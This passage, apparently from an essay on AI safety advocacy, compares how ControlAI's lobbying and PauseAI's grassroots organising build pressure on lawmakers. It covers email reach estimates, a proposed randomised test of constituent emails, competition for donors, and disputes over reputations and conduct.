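In practice neither group keeps to its role. PauseAI's German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and its main lobbyist works closely with ControlAI's staff and does much the same job. ControlAI has about 2,000 supporters who have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks. Amadori writes that it is also setting up volunteer groups around the United States to meet their federal representatives.

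ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, also accepts the need for a movement. He told a reader that he completely agreed with an old essay's claim that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could solve the problem. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about how to create public pressure on lawmakers. ControlAI finds supporters through advertising and asks them to email lawmakers. Fournes thinks collecting signatures and newsletter subscribers wins only shallow support, and that PauseAI is building deeper support among people who take up the issue as their own and persuade their friends.

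ControlAI's plan for growth gives some idea of what the top layer could achieve. With $50 million a year it expects to have two million American supporters within a year, and about 2% of its subscribers now respond to each request for action. If that rate held, each request would produce

2,000,000 × 0.02 = 40,000

messages, or about 92 for each of the 435 districts in the House of Representatives. That is under a tenth of what a member's office typically received in a single week in 2013. ControlAI therefore wants to concentrate on a few states, where its supporters might be numerous enough for politicians to notice.

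Keeping the two kinds of group separate also has advantages. The reader from CeSIA, the French AI safety organisation, credited PauseAI's French branch with publicly challenging Luc Julia, a prominent sceptic of AI risk, whose credibility then declined. The reader thought an organisation like CeSIA would have found it difficult to challenge him publicly itself.

### What ControlAI's emails can test

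ControlAI's British campaign has used both methods, so it should offer some evidence of whether they help each other. lgonza attributes five to ten of the signatories, or 4–8% of the total, to emails alone. Those emails came from a mailing list with about 50,000 British addresses.

Constituents' emails may matter more than the estimate suggests, because it covers only politicians whom the emails won over by themselves. PauseAI claims that a briefing works better if the politician has already heard from voters. If an MP ignored three emails, agreed to a meeting after the fourth and signed at the end of it, ControlAI would presumably credit the briefing. Even if emails doubled the success rate of briefings, the estimate could therefore stay at five to ten politicians.

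Most of the emailing began in the second half of 2025, after ControlAI had already started to win supporters through meetings. Briefings can evidently get lawmakers to sign a mild statement without much pressure from voters, so the strongest version of PauseAI's claim is false for that step. Whether briefings are enough for harder steps, such as voting against one's own party for a ban, is untested.

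ControlAI could test the claim properly at little cost. Before its next round of briefings, it could ask supporters to write to a randomly chosen half of the MPs on its list, and then compare how many in each half signed. The sample would be a problem, though. With 80 MPs in each half and about half of them signing, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.25/80 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.08,

so the test would reliably detect only a large effect, of 16 percentage points or more. Peers couldn't take part because they have no constituents. Even so, a result like that would be much better evidence than either group has now.

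### Competing for donors and attention

Money given to one group may be money the other would have received. PauseAI lists this among the ways it could do harm, and says it would scale back, hand over work or merge if a better use for the money appeared. ControlAI says that with $500 million it would want to fund groups that take other approaches.

ControlAI and PauseAI compete little for small donors, because ControlAI asks individuals for at least $100,000 and isn't set up to take less, while PauseAI welcomes small gifts. Tax rules also separate their donors, because gifts to ControlAI are not deductible. One reader had considered PauseAI US partly because it is a charity and most of the money he wanted to give was in a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charitable giving.

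Elmore wrote in 2024 that PauseAI US had unexpectedly received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on large-scale risks. An organisation that depends on a few large funders can lose most of its income in one decision. ControlAI may have an advantage in winning large grants because it can report a conversion rate for its briefings, while PauseAI had no figures for participation until it introduced its emailing tool in 2026. If funders favour the results that are easiest to count, lobbying will tend to win grants even if organising would do more good.

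The groups can also undermine each other by asking for different things. ControlAI might ask an MP to support a ban on superintelligence, while PauseAI asks for a pause on large training runs and PauseAI UK asks for developers to be made liable for harm. A nervous MP could support the mildest of these and tell everyone that she had acted. ControlAI tries to avoid such confusion by counting any staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure, but PauseAI uses those subjects to reach people who would not come to a meeting about extinction.

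I think ControlAI has the better argument about briefings, since an MP should leave knowing exactly what to do, and PauseAI the better one about recruitment, since few people start out worried about superintelligence. Fournes suggests that policy groups adapt the message for politicians while PauseAI keeps its public demand simple. That would work only if PauseAI's volunteers and ControlAI's staff asked each MP for the same thing.

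One reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that ControlAI treats a conflict of interests as a mistake that information can correct. If the reader is right, ControlAI needs allies who can put pressure on politicians. Another concern is that a well-funded campaign would provoke the industry into lobbying harder. Miotti replies that AI companies are increasing their lobbying anyway, and cites nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025.

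### Reputations and the dispute over PauseAI US

Each route also depends on people who may not want to be associated with the other. The CeSIA reader noticed that many people support slowing AI down but seem reluctant to do so under PauseAI's name, and that the Future of Life Institute's similar statement attracted far more support. Fournes attributes the difference to PauseAI's smaller reach, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024. But he also says that experts such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. ControlAI relies on those experts to persuade lawmakers, so a close association with PauseAI might hurt it.

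The sharpest dispute is about Elmore's posts on social media. A commenter on PauseAI's funding appeal said she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and had likened him to a supporter of slavery. He said she had also attacked Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, and staff at a group that lobbies Congress for AI safety. He thought this made it hard for people in the field to work with PauseAI US. He had asked both PauseAI organisations to object, and said both refused. PauseAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of Elmore's group.

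PauseAI US defended the substance of her criticism. Its development director, Alvaro Cuba, argued that people who join AI companies otherwise hear only praise on social media, so some scepticism is useful. The group also told her critic that taking such jobs is morally wrong, especially for someone who thinks the company may destroy humanity. It added that its main priority was organising volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another commenter called the group's reply dishonest because it dealt with her opinion of AI jobs and ignored the personal attacks.

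The donor with the charitable fund, who wasn't involved, read her posts, liked much of what he found and thought her influence was probably positive, though he had seen few details of the complaints by then. Her main critic said he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while she was there, but he still recommended it to people whose values it matched.

Elmore's defenders have a point that a movement against AI companies can hardly avoid criticising their staff. But criticising staff who lobby for AI safety is harder to justify if PauseAI's account of the four roles is right, because they would have to turn public pressure into law. Neither side mentioned a lawmaker who had refused a meeting because of Elmore's posts. The posts are more likely to make briefers stop sharing contacts, draft bills and advance notice of votes with her volunteers.

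Lobbyists can harm organisers in the same way. Oliver Habryka has accused ControlAI's leaders of being deceptive and deliberately blurring extinction risk with other problems. Miotti replied that they had talked publicly about extinction since 2023, including in an article for TIME and in a colleague's address to the House of Lords. He also asked for specific examples with sources. Backbenchers can't easily check technical claims, so they have to trust the person briefing them. An MP who caught ControlAI misleading her would probably also trust constituents' letters about superintelligence a little less.
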